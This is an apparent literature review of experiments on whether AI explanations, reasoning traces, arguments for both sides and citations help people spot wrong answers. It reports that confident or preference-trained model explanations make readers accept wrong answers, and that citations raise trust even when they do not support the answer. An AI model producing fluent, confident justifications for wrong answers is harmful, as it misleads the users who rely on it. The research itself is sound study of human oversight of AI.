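Their main example is a maze. Suppose an AI system says there is a way through. Without an explanation, a person has to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the system highlights a path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a route. They can accept the answer if the path works and solve the maze themselves if it doesn't. Even this check is limited, because a blocked path doesn't prove that the maze has no way through.

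On this view, it matters little whether an explanation reflects how the system reached its answer. A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, even if the system reached its answer by another method. By contrast, an accurate account of which words led a program to classify a review as fake may not help a reader decide whether the review is fake.

Fok and Weld sort 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In all five cases where they judge that people could verify the answer, the combination did better. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when people saw just the AI's answers and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

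This pattern supports the argument, but the two researchers classified studies whose results were already available. An answer can be more or less easy to check, depending partly on the person, so a researcher could decide that an explanation was verifiable because it had succeeded. Classifying the explanations before running the experiment would be a stronger test.

The newer experiments mostly fit this pattern. One exam question in the study by Steyvers and colleagues asks what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the model's explanation relies on conservation of momentum. Checking that reasoning takes some knowledge of physics, and without it a reader can judge only whether the explanation sounds right. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and they were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. With the false headlines, too, the explanations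 added claims that readers couldn't quickly check. Readers could see faulty logic in the text itself, however, and they found invalid explanations less convincing.

The LSAT result appears to be a counterexample. Fok and Weld class the explanations that Bansal and colleagues used for LSAT questions as not allowing verification. Yet when Cohen and colleagues reused them as their expert-written explanations, accuracy was 7 points higher than with the answer alone. With the AI-written comments on every option, it was 24 points higher. One reading is that people can check answers to LSAT questions, because the passage contains everything they need, but that they need help comparing the options. This reading fits the argument, but it was made after seeing the results.

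The argument is harder to apply to the visual puzzles. An explanation might be that each row gains one shape, which a reader could check by looking at the rows. If checking takes as much effort as solving the puzzle, the argument predicts no benefit from the explanation. Nobody measured that effort, so the result neither supports nor contradicts the argument.

A way to check an answer also helps only if people use it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants could use the links to verify the answer, but most never opened one.

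### A measure of whether explanations expose errors

Zhu and colleagues built this idea into their measure, which they call balanced verifiability. A rater judges whether an answer is right, first from the answer alone and then with the explanation. Each case falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the answer was right and whether the rater's judgement of the bare answer was correct. The score is the average of the rater's accuracy with the explanation in the four groups:

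**balanced verifiability = (A + B + C + D) ÷ 4**

- **A:** accuracy on wrong answers that the rater had misjudged without the explanation
- **B:** accuracy on wrong answers that the rater had judged correctly
- **C:** accuracy on right answers that the rater had misjudged
- **D:** accuracy on right answers that the rater had judged correctly

If an explanation convinces raters to accept every answer, they judge all the right answers correctly and all the wrong ones incorrectly, so the score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4, or 0.5. An explanation that changes nobody's judgement also scores 0.5, because raters stay wrong in groups A and C and correct in groups B and D. To score higher, an explanation has to correct mistaken judgements without overturning too many correct ones.

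The researchers mostly used language models as raters. As a check, they asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition-level maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. With about 150 judgements in each condition, this difference could easily be chance, but the explanations clearly gave these students no large benefit. The students could often judge the answers without help, so an explanation could save them little work.

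Cohen's kappa between the students and the language-model raters was about 0.5, which is usually considered moderate agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The main results are therefore better evidence about what information an explanation contains than about how ordinary users would respond to it. The model raters also reasoned before judging answers without explanations but judged those with explanations immediately, so the score partly reflects that difference.

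Training that made models more accurate did not reliably improve their explanations. Zhu and colleagues followed two small models through the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Accuracy on school-level maths problems rose by as much as 56 percentage points, but verifiability changed little. Training one of the models on people's preferences between responses made raters worse at recognising its wrong answers. Among errors that raters had missed without an explanation, they caught 71.7% with one before this training and 60.2% after it.

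The researchers then rewrote the explanations while keeping the answers fixed. Before the rewrite, scores ranged from 0.625 to 0.778. The table shows the range of changes across three models, with two question sets in each column.

| Change to the explanation | Maths questions | Factual questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Restyle it (formal, numbered steps or simplified)** | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
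| **Compare it with the model's other attempts** | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| **Add the results of a fact-check** | Not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Restyling had mixed effects, and all three styles lowered scores on the school-level maths problems. Making the least confident explanations sound less certain brought little improvement. Adding information about possible mistakes did help. For maths, another model compared the explanation with several alternative attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. The method didn't work consistently for factual questions. This may be because several attempts at a factual question can repeat the same false belief, whereas a mistake in one calculation is likely to show up as a disagreement.

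For those, the researchers had a stronger model check each claim and mark the ones it found false or impossible to verify. This improved the score for all three models. But the reader was seeing a second opinion from a more capable system, and a developer with access to that system might do better to have it answer the question itself.

### Length, fluency and low effort

Length is the most directly tested of these three possible reasons why explanations mislead. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations increased confidence, but the longer versions also contained more supporting details, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of extra words from that of extra reasons. Length also can't account for every misleading explanation, since Danry and colleagues found no significant difference in word count or reading level between their deceptive and honest explanations.

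Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read explanations shallowly and treat length as a sign of accuracy. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how closely anyone read. Danry and colleagues offer an indirect test, since they gave participants questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. If low effort were the main problem, people who did well on these questions should have been harder to mislead, but the researchers found no significant effect. Students in the LSAT experiment were paid for correct answers, so they had a reason to make an effort, but they still left most of the model's errors uncorrected. Some readers may have tried to check and been unable to.

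The evidence on fluency is weaker still. Zhu and colleagues propose that training models on people's preferences makes explanations for wrong answers more polished and so removes cues to the error. Their results are consistent with this, but they didn't measure fluency or test its effect on human readers separately from other factors.

Steyvers and colleagues propose, but did not test, two reasons why a model might write a confident explanation for an answer to which it assigns a low probability. Training may reward long, detailed explanations because people prefer them, or the model may simply continue with text that fits the answer it has already given. The second possibility matters for interpreting the experiments, because Steyvers and colleagues, Danry and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all had a model explain an answer that was already fixed. In the LSAT experiment, where explanations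 helped most, the model had to comment on every option.

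## Do arguments for both sides, or the model's visible reasoning, help people tell right answers from wrong?

A model that can argue convincingly for a wrong answer can often argue against it too. A contrastive explanation shows both arguments side by side, so the reader can compare them rather than judge one by how plausible it sounds. Another option is to show the reasoning trace, the text a reasoning model produces before its final answer. A trace may contain doubts and false starts that a polished explanation leaves out, and these might alert a reader to an error.

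### Arguments for and against a claim

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of contrastive explanations. In it, 80 people recruited online each judged whether 20 claims were true or false, and half of the claims were true. The claims came from a collection of statements meant to fool other people, which volunteers and paid workers write using Wikipedia. The researchers kept only claims that took at least two sentences of Wikipedia to check, and they discouraged participants from searching the web.

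There were five groups of 16 people. One group saw only the claim, and another also saw ten paragraphs that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia. A third saw a plain explanation, in which ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) judged the claim true or false and gave its reasons. The fourth, the contrastive group, saw one ChatGPT paragraph on why the claim was true and another on why it was false. The fifth saw both the Wikipedia paragraphs and the plain explanation.

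ChatGPT wrote each explanation with the retrieved passages as input, and its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly when ChatGPT's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| | Claim only | Passages | Plain explanation | Contrastive explanation | Passages and plain explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Claims ChatGPT got right** | 61% | 79% | 87% | 73% | 87% |
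| **Claims ChatGPT got wrong** | 49% | 54% | 35% | 56% | 43% |

People who read the plain explanation followed ChatGPT most of the time. When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, they were right 35% of the time, less often than people who had no help. Contrastive explanations, which argue both sides, raised accuracy on these claims to 56% (p = .009) but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the claims ChatGPT got right (p = .008).

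Even 56% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. But people who saw the two arguments did better than people who saw only the claim, whether ChatGPT's verdict was right or wrong. The arguments therefore seem to have contained some useful information, although Si and colleagues don't report a statistical test of that comparison.

The plain explanation gave one argument and ChatGPT's verdict, while the contrastive display gave two arguments and no verdict. Hiding the verdict could by itself make people less likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of adding a second argument.

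### How people chose between two arguments

Participants also wrote down how they reached their decisions. With contrastive explanations, 41.8% of the reasons compared the strength of the two arguments. One person wrote that the supporting argument "seems like it's trying too hard to make the claim true".

In another 26.9% of the reasons, participants noted that both arguments supported the same conclusion. For example, one false claim was that the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane* had sold for over a hundred thousand dollars. Participants noticed that even the argument for the claim mentioned more than one sled. In several other cases, ChatGPT didn't follow the instruction to argue for the wrong side, and people took this as a sign that there was no good argument for it.

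Comparing arguments for both sides helps people tell right answers from wrong when the argument for the wrong side is visibly weak. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The argument against it relied on counting proposals for future missions as visits and treating Neptune's 14 moons as a contradiction of "more than 13". A careful reader could reject that argument without knowing anything about Neptune.

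Other wrong arguments gave readers no such help. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre had led the New York Yankees to four championships and ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. He actually ranked fifth. ChatGPT's argument against the claim gave the correct rank, but its argument for the claim repeated that he ranked third, and both cited Wikipedia. A reader who didn't follow baseball had two confident statements and no way to check either, and some participants chose the wrong one. A second argument can show readers which fact is in dispute, but in a case like this they still need the source to find out which argument is right.

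Some people who saw only a plain explanation also found errors by reading closely. When these people correctly rejected a wrong verdict, 40.7% of the reasons they gave mentioned that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labelled as false a true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. Kim and colleagues similarly found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

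### Reading the passages instead

People who read the Wikipedia passages were about as accurate overall as people who read the plain explanation (73% and 74%), but they took 2.53 minutes per claim instead of 1.01. They were misled much less when ChatGPT was wrong, and judged 54% of those claims correctly. The contrastive explanation was not significantly better than the passages, and its users scored six points lower on the claims ChatGPT got right.

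Accuracy also depended on how much of the evidence the search found. The retrieved passages contained all the evidence needed for 81.5% of the claims. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 80.4% of the time on those claims and 67.6% on the others. People's judgements were also less accurate when the search had missed some of the evidence, so the passages and the explanations could fail on the same claims.

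People who saw both the passages and the plain explanation correctly judged 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 35% for people who saw only the explanation. The paper's introduction calls this a significant reduction in overreliance, but its results section reports that the difference was not significant (p = .15). People who saw both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they didn't save time as people with only the explanation did.

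Si and colleagues conclude that showing both brings no benefit over the passages alone, but their data don't rule one out. People shown both were eight points more accurate on claims ChatGPT got right (p = .07) and 11 points less accurate on claims it got wrong. At these rates, if a model were right 78% of the time, people would be about 77% accurate with both and about 74% accurate with the passages alone. With 16 people in each group, this difference could easily be chance.

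### When are two arguments better than one?

Compared with the plain display, the contrastive display raised people's accuracy by 21 points on the claims ChatGPT got wrong and lowered it by 14 points on the claims it got right. At these rates, the contrastive display leads to more correct judgements overall only if the model is right less than 60% of the time (21 ÷ (21 + 14)).

| Model accuracy | People's accuracy, plain explanation | People's accuracy, contrastive explanation |
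|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| 60% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 78% | 75.6% | 69.3% |
| 90% | 81.8% | 71.3% |

The contrastive display reduced overreliance, but it probably made people less accurate overall because ChatGPT was right 78% of the time. If half the verdicts had been wrong, people would have been more accurate with the contrastive display than with the other one. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about the same claims without giving it any passages, it was right 59.5% of the time. That is almost exactly the break-even point, so the two displays might have done about equally well, though people may respond differently to explanations written without passages.

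The 60% break-even estimate has a standard error of about 13 points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 85%. This calculation uses the variation between participants reported in the paper and treats the gain and the loss as independent. At 78% accuracy, the contrastive display's disadvantage is about six points, with a standard error of about four. The experiment gives good evidence that the contrastive display helped people when the model's verdict was wrong and hurt them when it was right, but weaker evidence about which display was better overall for this model.

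### Exam problems that people couldn't solve

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared reasoning traces with contrastive explanations shown alongside the model's answer. It used maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants had finished secondary school, so they knew some of the subject matter, but most could not have solved the problems. The researchers wanted them to depend on the explanation.

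Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that makes its full trace available. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. They didn't have to supply their own answers, so the study measures how well people spotted errors, not whether they could correct them.

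The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays:

- the answer only
- the answer with the full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, written by a smaller model
- the answer with a one-sided explanation of why it was correct
- the answer with a contrastive explanation, giving reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect

The summary is closest to what many people see, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a shortened version of the trace and hide the original. A separate model wrote the one-sided and contrastive explanations after R1 had answered, without access to R1's trace.

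The traces can be long and repetitive. R1's trace for one integral problem introduced a shortcut and applied it, then included the question "Is that property always valid?" and derived the shortcut again before continuing. The summary stated the shortcut and the result in a few sentences but left out the question, which is the part of the trace that might have helped a reader judge the answer.

### What "false trust" measures

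The paper's main measure is false trust, the share of the answers people accepted that were in fact wrong:

**false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted**

This differs from the rate at which people accept wrong answers, the usual measure of overreliance. The table shows both. "Accepted" means the participant judged the answer correct.

| | Answer only | Reasoning trace | Summary of trace | One-sided explanation | Contrastive explanation |
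|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Right answers accepted** | 60.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| **Wrong answers accepted** | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 46.9% |
| **False trust** | 47.3% | 41.9% | 43.6% | 43.9% | 40.9% |
| **Accuracy of people's judgements** | 53.1% | 60.5% | 57.5% | 58.0% | 60.4% |

False trust was more than five points lower with the trace than with the answer only. People accepted wrong answers equally often in both conditions, but they accepted more of the right answers with the trace, which increased the total they accepted. A display can therefore reduce false trust without helping people catch more errors. False trust also depends on how often the model is right. If R1 had been right nine times in ten and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the study, false trust with the trace would have been about 7%.

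Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their own figures false trust was highest with the answer alone. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people who saw only an answer didn't know enough to judge it. If overreliance means accepting wrong answers, only the one-sided explanation increased it, by 3.8 points.

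The trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as the contrastive explanation did, although the abstract also describes the contrastive explanation as the only display that genuinely helped. People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 21.0 points with the trace, 20.8 points with the contrastive explanation and about 6 points with the answer only. Compared with the answer only, the contrastive explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 7.3 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by the same amount. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged.

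Which of these is better depends on the model's accuracy. People judged wrong answers 7.1 points more accurately with the contrastive explanation than with the trace, but right answers 7.3 points less accurately, so the two break even when the model is right about 49% of the time. Above that, people would have made more correct judgements with the trace. The break-even between the contrastive and one-sided explanations is about 64%, close to the 60% from the study by Si and colleagues, but its standard error is about 28 points, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

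### How much can 25 people per display show?

Palod and colleagues compared the contrastive explanation with each of the other displays, using a regression model that allowed for differences between people and between problems. People who saw the contrastive explanation made significantly more accurate judgements than people who saw only the answer (p = .032), and accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw the one-sided explanation (p = .017).

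Simpler comparisons in the same paper are less favourable to the contrastive explanation. Its 7.3-point advantage in accuracy over the answer alone has a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to +17.0 points. The interval for its effect on wrong answers, compared with the one-sided explanation, also includes zero. Ordinary tests on the same percentages that treat every judgement as independent give p-values of about .15 and .12. These tests probably understate the uncertainty because each person made eight judgements, so the regression's significant results are surprisingly precise. The researchers also made 15 comparisons in the regression analysis and report no correction for the possibility that some would look significant by chance.

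Each acceptance rate in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference between two displays has a standard error of about seven points. It would have to be about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance. The study is too small to establish whether the trace or the contrastive explanation was better, or whether a summary was worse than a full trace.

One difference does reach that size. People accepted right answers 14.6 percentage points more often when they saw the trace than when they saw only the answer, and an ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about .03. The researchers didn't test this difference, because they compared every other condition with the contrastive explanation. The result tentatively suggests that visible reasoning reassured people about right answers without making wrong ones more convincing.

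The evidence on people with different levels of knowledge is weaker still, because it divides the same 25 people further. Participants who said they couldn't solve a problem judged answers about equally accurately with the trace, the summary and the contrastive explanation (58.9%, 57.0% and 56.7%), and less accurately with the answer only (46.7%). Those who thought they might solve it with more time did best with the contrastive explanation (64.0%) and much worse with the summary (51.8%). A short, tidy summary may mislead people who know just enough to follow it, but testing this would need a larger study.

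### What the arguments and traces contained

The arguments against an answer in this study were often vague. R1 solved the integral problem correctly, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes someone could make, such as a wrong sign or a missing factor of a half. It didn't show that R1 had made any of them. Such reasons could apply to almost any answer, so they may make people more cautious without helping them see which answers to doubt.

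More specific comparisons may work better. In the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, comments on all four options helped students with right and wrong answers alike. The students also rated these explanations higher than the other displays for understanding, clarity and trust, so a display that covers several answers needn't be unpopular.

Participants in the exam-problem study were less satisfied with the traces. They said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, compared with 64.0% for the summary, 72.4% for the contrastive explanation and 83.0% for the one-sided explanation. The explanations they found most helpful for understanding the model were ones that a different model had written afterwards.

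When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace seems to have been a useful warning. But people may also have rated a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

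*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) also reports that people find raw traces hard to read. In four separate studies, participants rated R1's traces, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or program-generated reasoning known to be correct. R1's traces got the highest ratings for mental effort and frustration. These ratings don't show whether people judged the answers any less accurately, but someone with an ordinary question may not read a trace closely enough to benefit from it.

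### Reasoning can distract people from what they know

In the studies above, people had to judge answers on subjects they knew little about. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) examines what happens when people know something the model doesn't. In a preregistered experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers and decided whether to hire 40 fictional candidates. They made a decision alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. They earned money for each correct decision.

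For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the correct decision. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating, so they should have overruled it more often in the second half.

One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, another saw one paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three. The table's last row shows how much people's accuracy rose once they had the personality rating.

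| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Agreement with the AI, same information** | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| **Agreement with the AI, person has extra information** | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| **Gain in accuracy from the extra information** | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups relied less on the AI when they knew more than it did, but the groups that saw reasoning adjusted less. They also gained significantly less from the extra information, whether the reasoning was brief (p = .042) or extensive (p = .002). Neither having people decide alone beforehand nor telling them what the AI was missing prevented this.

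People who saw reasoning gained less, but they may not have ended up much less accurate. The researchers report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information, so those groups started from a higher level. That would reduce their gain even if everyone finished at the same level. The agreement rates also combine right and wrong recommendations, so they don't show how much of the extra agreement was overreliance.

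This experiment also showed people an edited version of the model's reasoning instead of the raw trace. The researchers had a model rewrite Gemini's trace as three reasons for the final decision, phrased as if the model were still working the problem out. The brief version kept only one reason. For example, one reason against a candidate was that the company had previously turned down someone with better education and the same experience. The rewriting removed doubts and alternatives, so people read something close to a one-sided explanation. The result is therefore more relevant to products that show a tidy account of the model's thinking than to those that show the whole trace.

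People agreed with the model to almost the same extent whether its reasoning was brief or extensive. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, but people may feel surer of an answer without accepting it more often.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that explanations of varying persuasiveness appeared to make people rely more on an AI's predictions, but did not meaningfully improve their average accuracy or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Persuasive explanations also made people's decisions slower and their response times more variable, which is a drawback in urgent work.

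### Can people find the mistakes in visible reasoning?

Visible reasoning can expose a wrong answer only if the reader notices where the reasoning goes wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice. They had a model write step-by-step reasoning about 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture and a short description, ending in a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. They left some of the reasoning intact and edited the rest to leave out an important step, contradict itself or include an invented detail. Each of 800 participants read one example, said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated their agreement with the verdict from 1 to 7.

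| | No planted error | Missing step | Contradiction | Invented detail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Said there was an error** | 15.5% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| **Agreement with the verdict (1–7)** | 4.21 | 4.00 | 3.52 | 3.38 |

People noticed most contradictions and invented details, but only 39.4% of missing steps. Even that figure somewhat overstates detection, since 15.5% of people reported an error when the researchers hadn't planted one. Missing steps also barely reduced agreement with the verdict. They are hard to notice because everything on the page may be true and consistent, so the reader has to work out what should have been there. When Park and colleagues examined unedited reasoning from six models that work with images, missing steps were the most common kind of error.

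Confident wording, such as "clearly" or "without doubt", reduced the odds that people reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, while their agreement and trust stayed about the same. A model that leaves out expressions of doubt when it summarises a reasoning trace could therefore make the remaining mistakes harder to find.

Ordinary users, who are reading for an answer, may notice fewer errors than the participants, whom the researchers asked directly whether the reasoning contained one. The main results also combine right and wrong verdicts, so they don't show whether noticing a flaw led people to better judgements. A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and a reader who rejects that answer because of the fault will be wrong.

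## Do citations raise trust even when they do not support the answer?

A citation lets readers check an answer outside the chat, but it may also reassure people who never open it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to real, relevant pages made people accept fewer wrong answers. Assistants also cite pages unrelated to the sentence they're meant to support, and two experiments have tested whether even these citations make people trust an answer more.

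### Trust as a willingness not to check

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) draws on an idea from the philosopher Annette Baier, which the paper calls "anti-monitoring", that to trust someone is to stop watching what they do. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't supervise the repair. For chatbots, this implies that a citation should raise trust even among people who don't check it, because it makes checking possible. It also implies that people who do check should trust the answer less than those who don't.

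The researchers built a website where 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own choosing. GPT-4 answered, and the site cut long answers to three sentences. The site randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one or five. Citations appeared as bracketed numbers, which showed a web address only when someone moved the mouse over them. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

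GPT-4 hadn't used any of the cited pages. The site found the "valid" citations by searching Google for the text of the answer and taking the top results, so these pages were on the same subject but may not have supported the answer. The "random" citations were links the site had found for other participants' questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both groups with citations gave significantly higher ratings than the group without, but the difference between one and five citations was not significant.

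### Did random citations raise trust?

Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that citations increased trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. In a regression that controlled for participants' age, politics and other characteristics, answers with valid citations scored 0.39 points higher than answers with none and 0.27 points higher than answers with random citations. That puts random citations 0.13 points above no citations. They report no test of this difference across all answers. Based on a rough calculation from the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, its standard error is about 0.11, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

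The true uncertainty is larger because the analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, even though each person gave ten. If ratings from the same person correlated at 0.3, for example, the standard errors would nearly double. The advantage of valid citations over no citations would still be statistically significant, but the gap between valid and random citations would not.

That gap is also hard to explain. People moved the mouse over a citation on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. Even if everyone who uncovered a random address had taken a full point off their rating, the average would have fallen by only about 0.1. On the other answers, a random citation looked exactly like a valid one, so the ratings could reflect only the presence of a number in brackets. This is better evidence that people reward citations without looking at them than the comparison of random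 citations with none is.

### People who checked trusted less

Participants who checked citations gave lower trust ratings, as the anti-monitoring idea predicts. This is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the citations at random but participants chose whether to check them. Some may have checked because they already doubted the answer, and others may have lowered their rating because the address looked wrong. Certain questions may also prompt both doubt and checking. Each answer received only one rating, so there is no record of what people thought before they checked.

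When people checked a random citation, they rated their trust in the answer at 7.55 on average, which is not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. But they didn't lose trust in the chatbot itself. Ding and colleagues found no significant difference between ratings for the three questions before a check and the three after it, even when the citation was random.

In the five-citation group, 58% of participants checked a citation at least once, compared with 25% in the one-citation group. Five citation numbers may have made people more curious, or they may have been easier to hover over by accident. A "check" in this study didn't require reading anything beyond the web address. The researchers didn't score GPT-4's answers as right or wrong, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the extra trust was misplaced.

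### Identical answers with and without links

For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger preregistered experiment with 4,927 US adults. They collected answers from Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results, and showed everyone the same text. Five of the nine queries concerned policy debates, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The other four were about policies to fight inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and the effects of climate change.

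Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for whether it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The measure of trust was the average of these ratings, with the bias rating reversed. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend interested in the topic.

One group of 814 people saw the answers without links, and another of 785 saw them with clickable references. The references raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12. Both effects are about 0.07 standard deviations, less than half the effect of valid citations in the study by Ding and colleagues (about 0.16). Both are highly significant in Li and Aral's main analysis, but that analysis doesn't account for each person having rated nine answers. When the researchers reshuffled the group assignments to see how often chance alone would produce differences at least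 this large, the p-values were .030 for trust and .044 for sharing.

A third group saw a line under each answer saying what percentage of users had found it helpful. The percentage was a random number. Answers with low percentages (5% to 35%) scored 0.21 points lower on trust than answers with high percentages (65% to 95%), a difference more than twice as large as the one references made.

References significantly raised trust on only three of the nine queries, including the one about inflation. Google's answer to that query was wrong. It recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. In this one case, people trusted a wrong answer more when it came with its references, even though a reader who noticed the article's subject could have spotted the mistake.

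### What counted as an invalid reference?

People in the reference group saw valid references with some answers and one invalid reference with others. Li and Aral left out the inflation and vaccine queries, where Google's own answers were inaccurate. They replaced one link with a broken link for five of the other seven queries, and with a working link to an irrelevant page for the other two.

Trust was 0.021 points lower with an invalid link, and willingness to share was 0.008 points lower, but neither difference was significant. The 95% confidence interval for trust runs from about −0.05 to +0.01, so an invalid link probably didn't remove all of the benefit of having references.

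Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". But only one of the links in each altered answer was bad, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when none of the links support the answer.

Few participants may have found the invalid link. People with references spent about six seconds longer on each answer and made about one extra click for every three answers, and some of those clicks may have been on other parts of the page. The extra attention was greatest on the first answers they saw, but an invalid link in the first answer didn't measurably reduce trust either. The result is therefore much more informative about people who glance at references than about people who open them.

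### Highlighting confident and doubtful statements

Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting in a group of 817 people, who saw the same answers without links. Green meant that Google Search had found content similar to the statement, and orange meant that it had found different content or nothing relevant. The researchers added the colours themselves, using green for statements with valid references and orange for claims that conflicted with other evidence online. The colours therefore indicated outside support rather than the model's internal confidence.

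Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points and willingness to share by 0.18. The researchers conclude that showing the system's confidence lowers trust whether that confidence is high or low. Their design doesn't establish this, because the highlighted answers had either both green and orange or only orange, never green alone.

Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. The average drop was 0.16, so if people saw the two versions equally often, trust fell by about a third of a point with orange alone and hardly changed with both colours. Li and Aral, however, report that trust fell in both versions. Most of the drop still seems to come from answers with only warnings, and green may have offset some of the effect of orange.

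People who saw highlighted answers spent about five seconds less on each one than people who saw plain text, so the timings give no sign that highlighting made them read more carefully. It's also unknown whether highlighting made people more sceptical of wrong statements, because the trust scores don't separate those from right ones.

### Search results next to true and false answers

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) used answers they knew to be true or false in *Catch Me if You Search*. They had three language models answer 54 general questions and then write two false versions of each answer, one with a minor error and one with a major error. For example, the true answer to what happens if you swallow gum was that it generally passes through the digestive system. The minor error was that gum can often block the intestines, and the major error was that it wraps around the organs and causes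 uncontrollable laughter.

Each of 560 participants rated the accuracy of nine answers, three of each kind, on a scale from 1 to 5. The control group saw only the answers. The "static" group also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results for the question. The "dynamic" group had to run a search themselves, using the researchers' query or their own version of it, and upload a screenshot of the results.

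| Average rating | No search results | Static results | Own search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Accuracy, true answers** | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| **Accuracy, minor errors** | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| **Accuracy, major errors** | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| **Overall opinion of the model** | 3.55 | 3.34 | 3.33 |

Both kinds of search results significantly lowered the ratings of false answers. About 91% of the results contained at least one correct answer, so most participants could have spotted an error. People in the static group could read the text of the results without opening anything, which removed the main obstacle in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where most people never opened a link.

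Only people who searched for themselves rated true answers higher than the control group did. Nahar and colleagues coded the two sets of results as equally relevant and correct, so better results don't explain the difference. They suggest that people discount evidence when an AI system supplies it to support its own answer. A simpler possibility is that people who had to run a search paid more attention to what they found. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and the difference from the control group is small (0.18 points, p = .036).

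Even with search results, people rated answers with minor errors about 3.4 out of 5, closer to accurate than inaccurate. The search results in this study came from a query about the question, whereas an assistant's citations normally point to pages it used or selected for its answer. A fresh search may therefore turn up evidence against the answer more often than those citations would.

People thought less of the model when they saw search results, although the answers were the same. They found more of its mistakes and had more to read. Adding useful evidence may therefore lower users' opinion of a product.

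### Why did links help in some experiments and only reassure in others?

The four experiments showed people different material and asked them to do different things with it.

| | Material shown | Questions | What people did | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kim and colleagues** | Real, relevant and mostly accurate pages | Factual | Gave an answer | Accepted fewer wrong answers |
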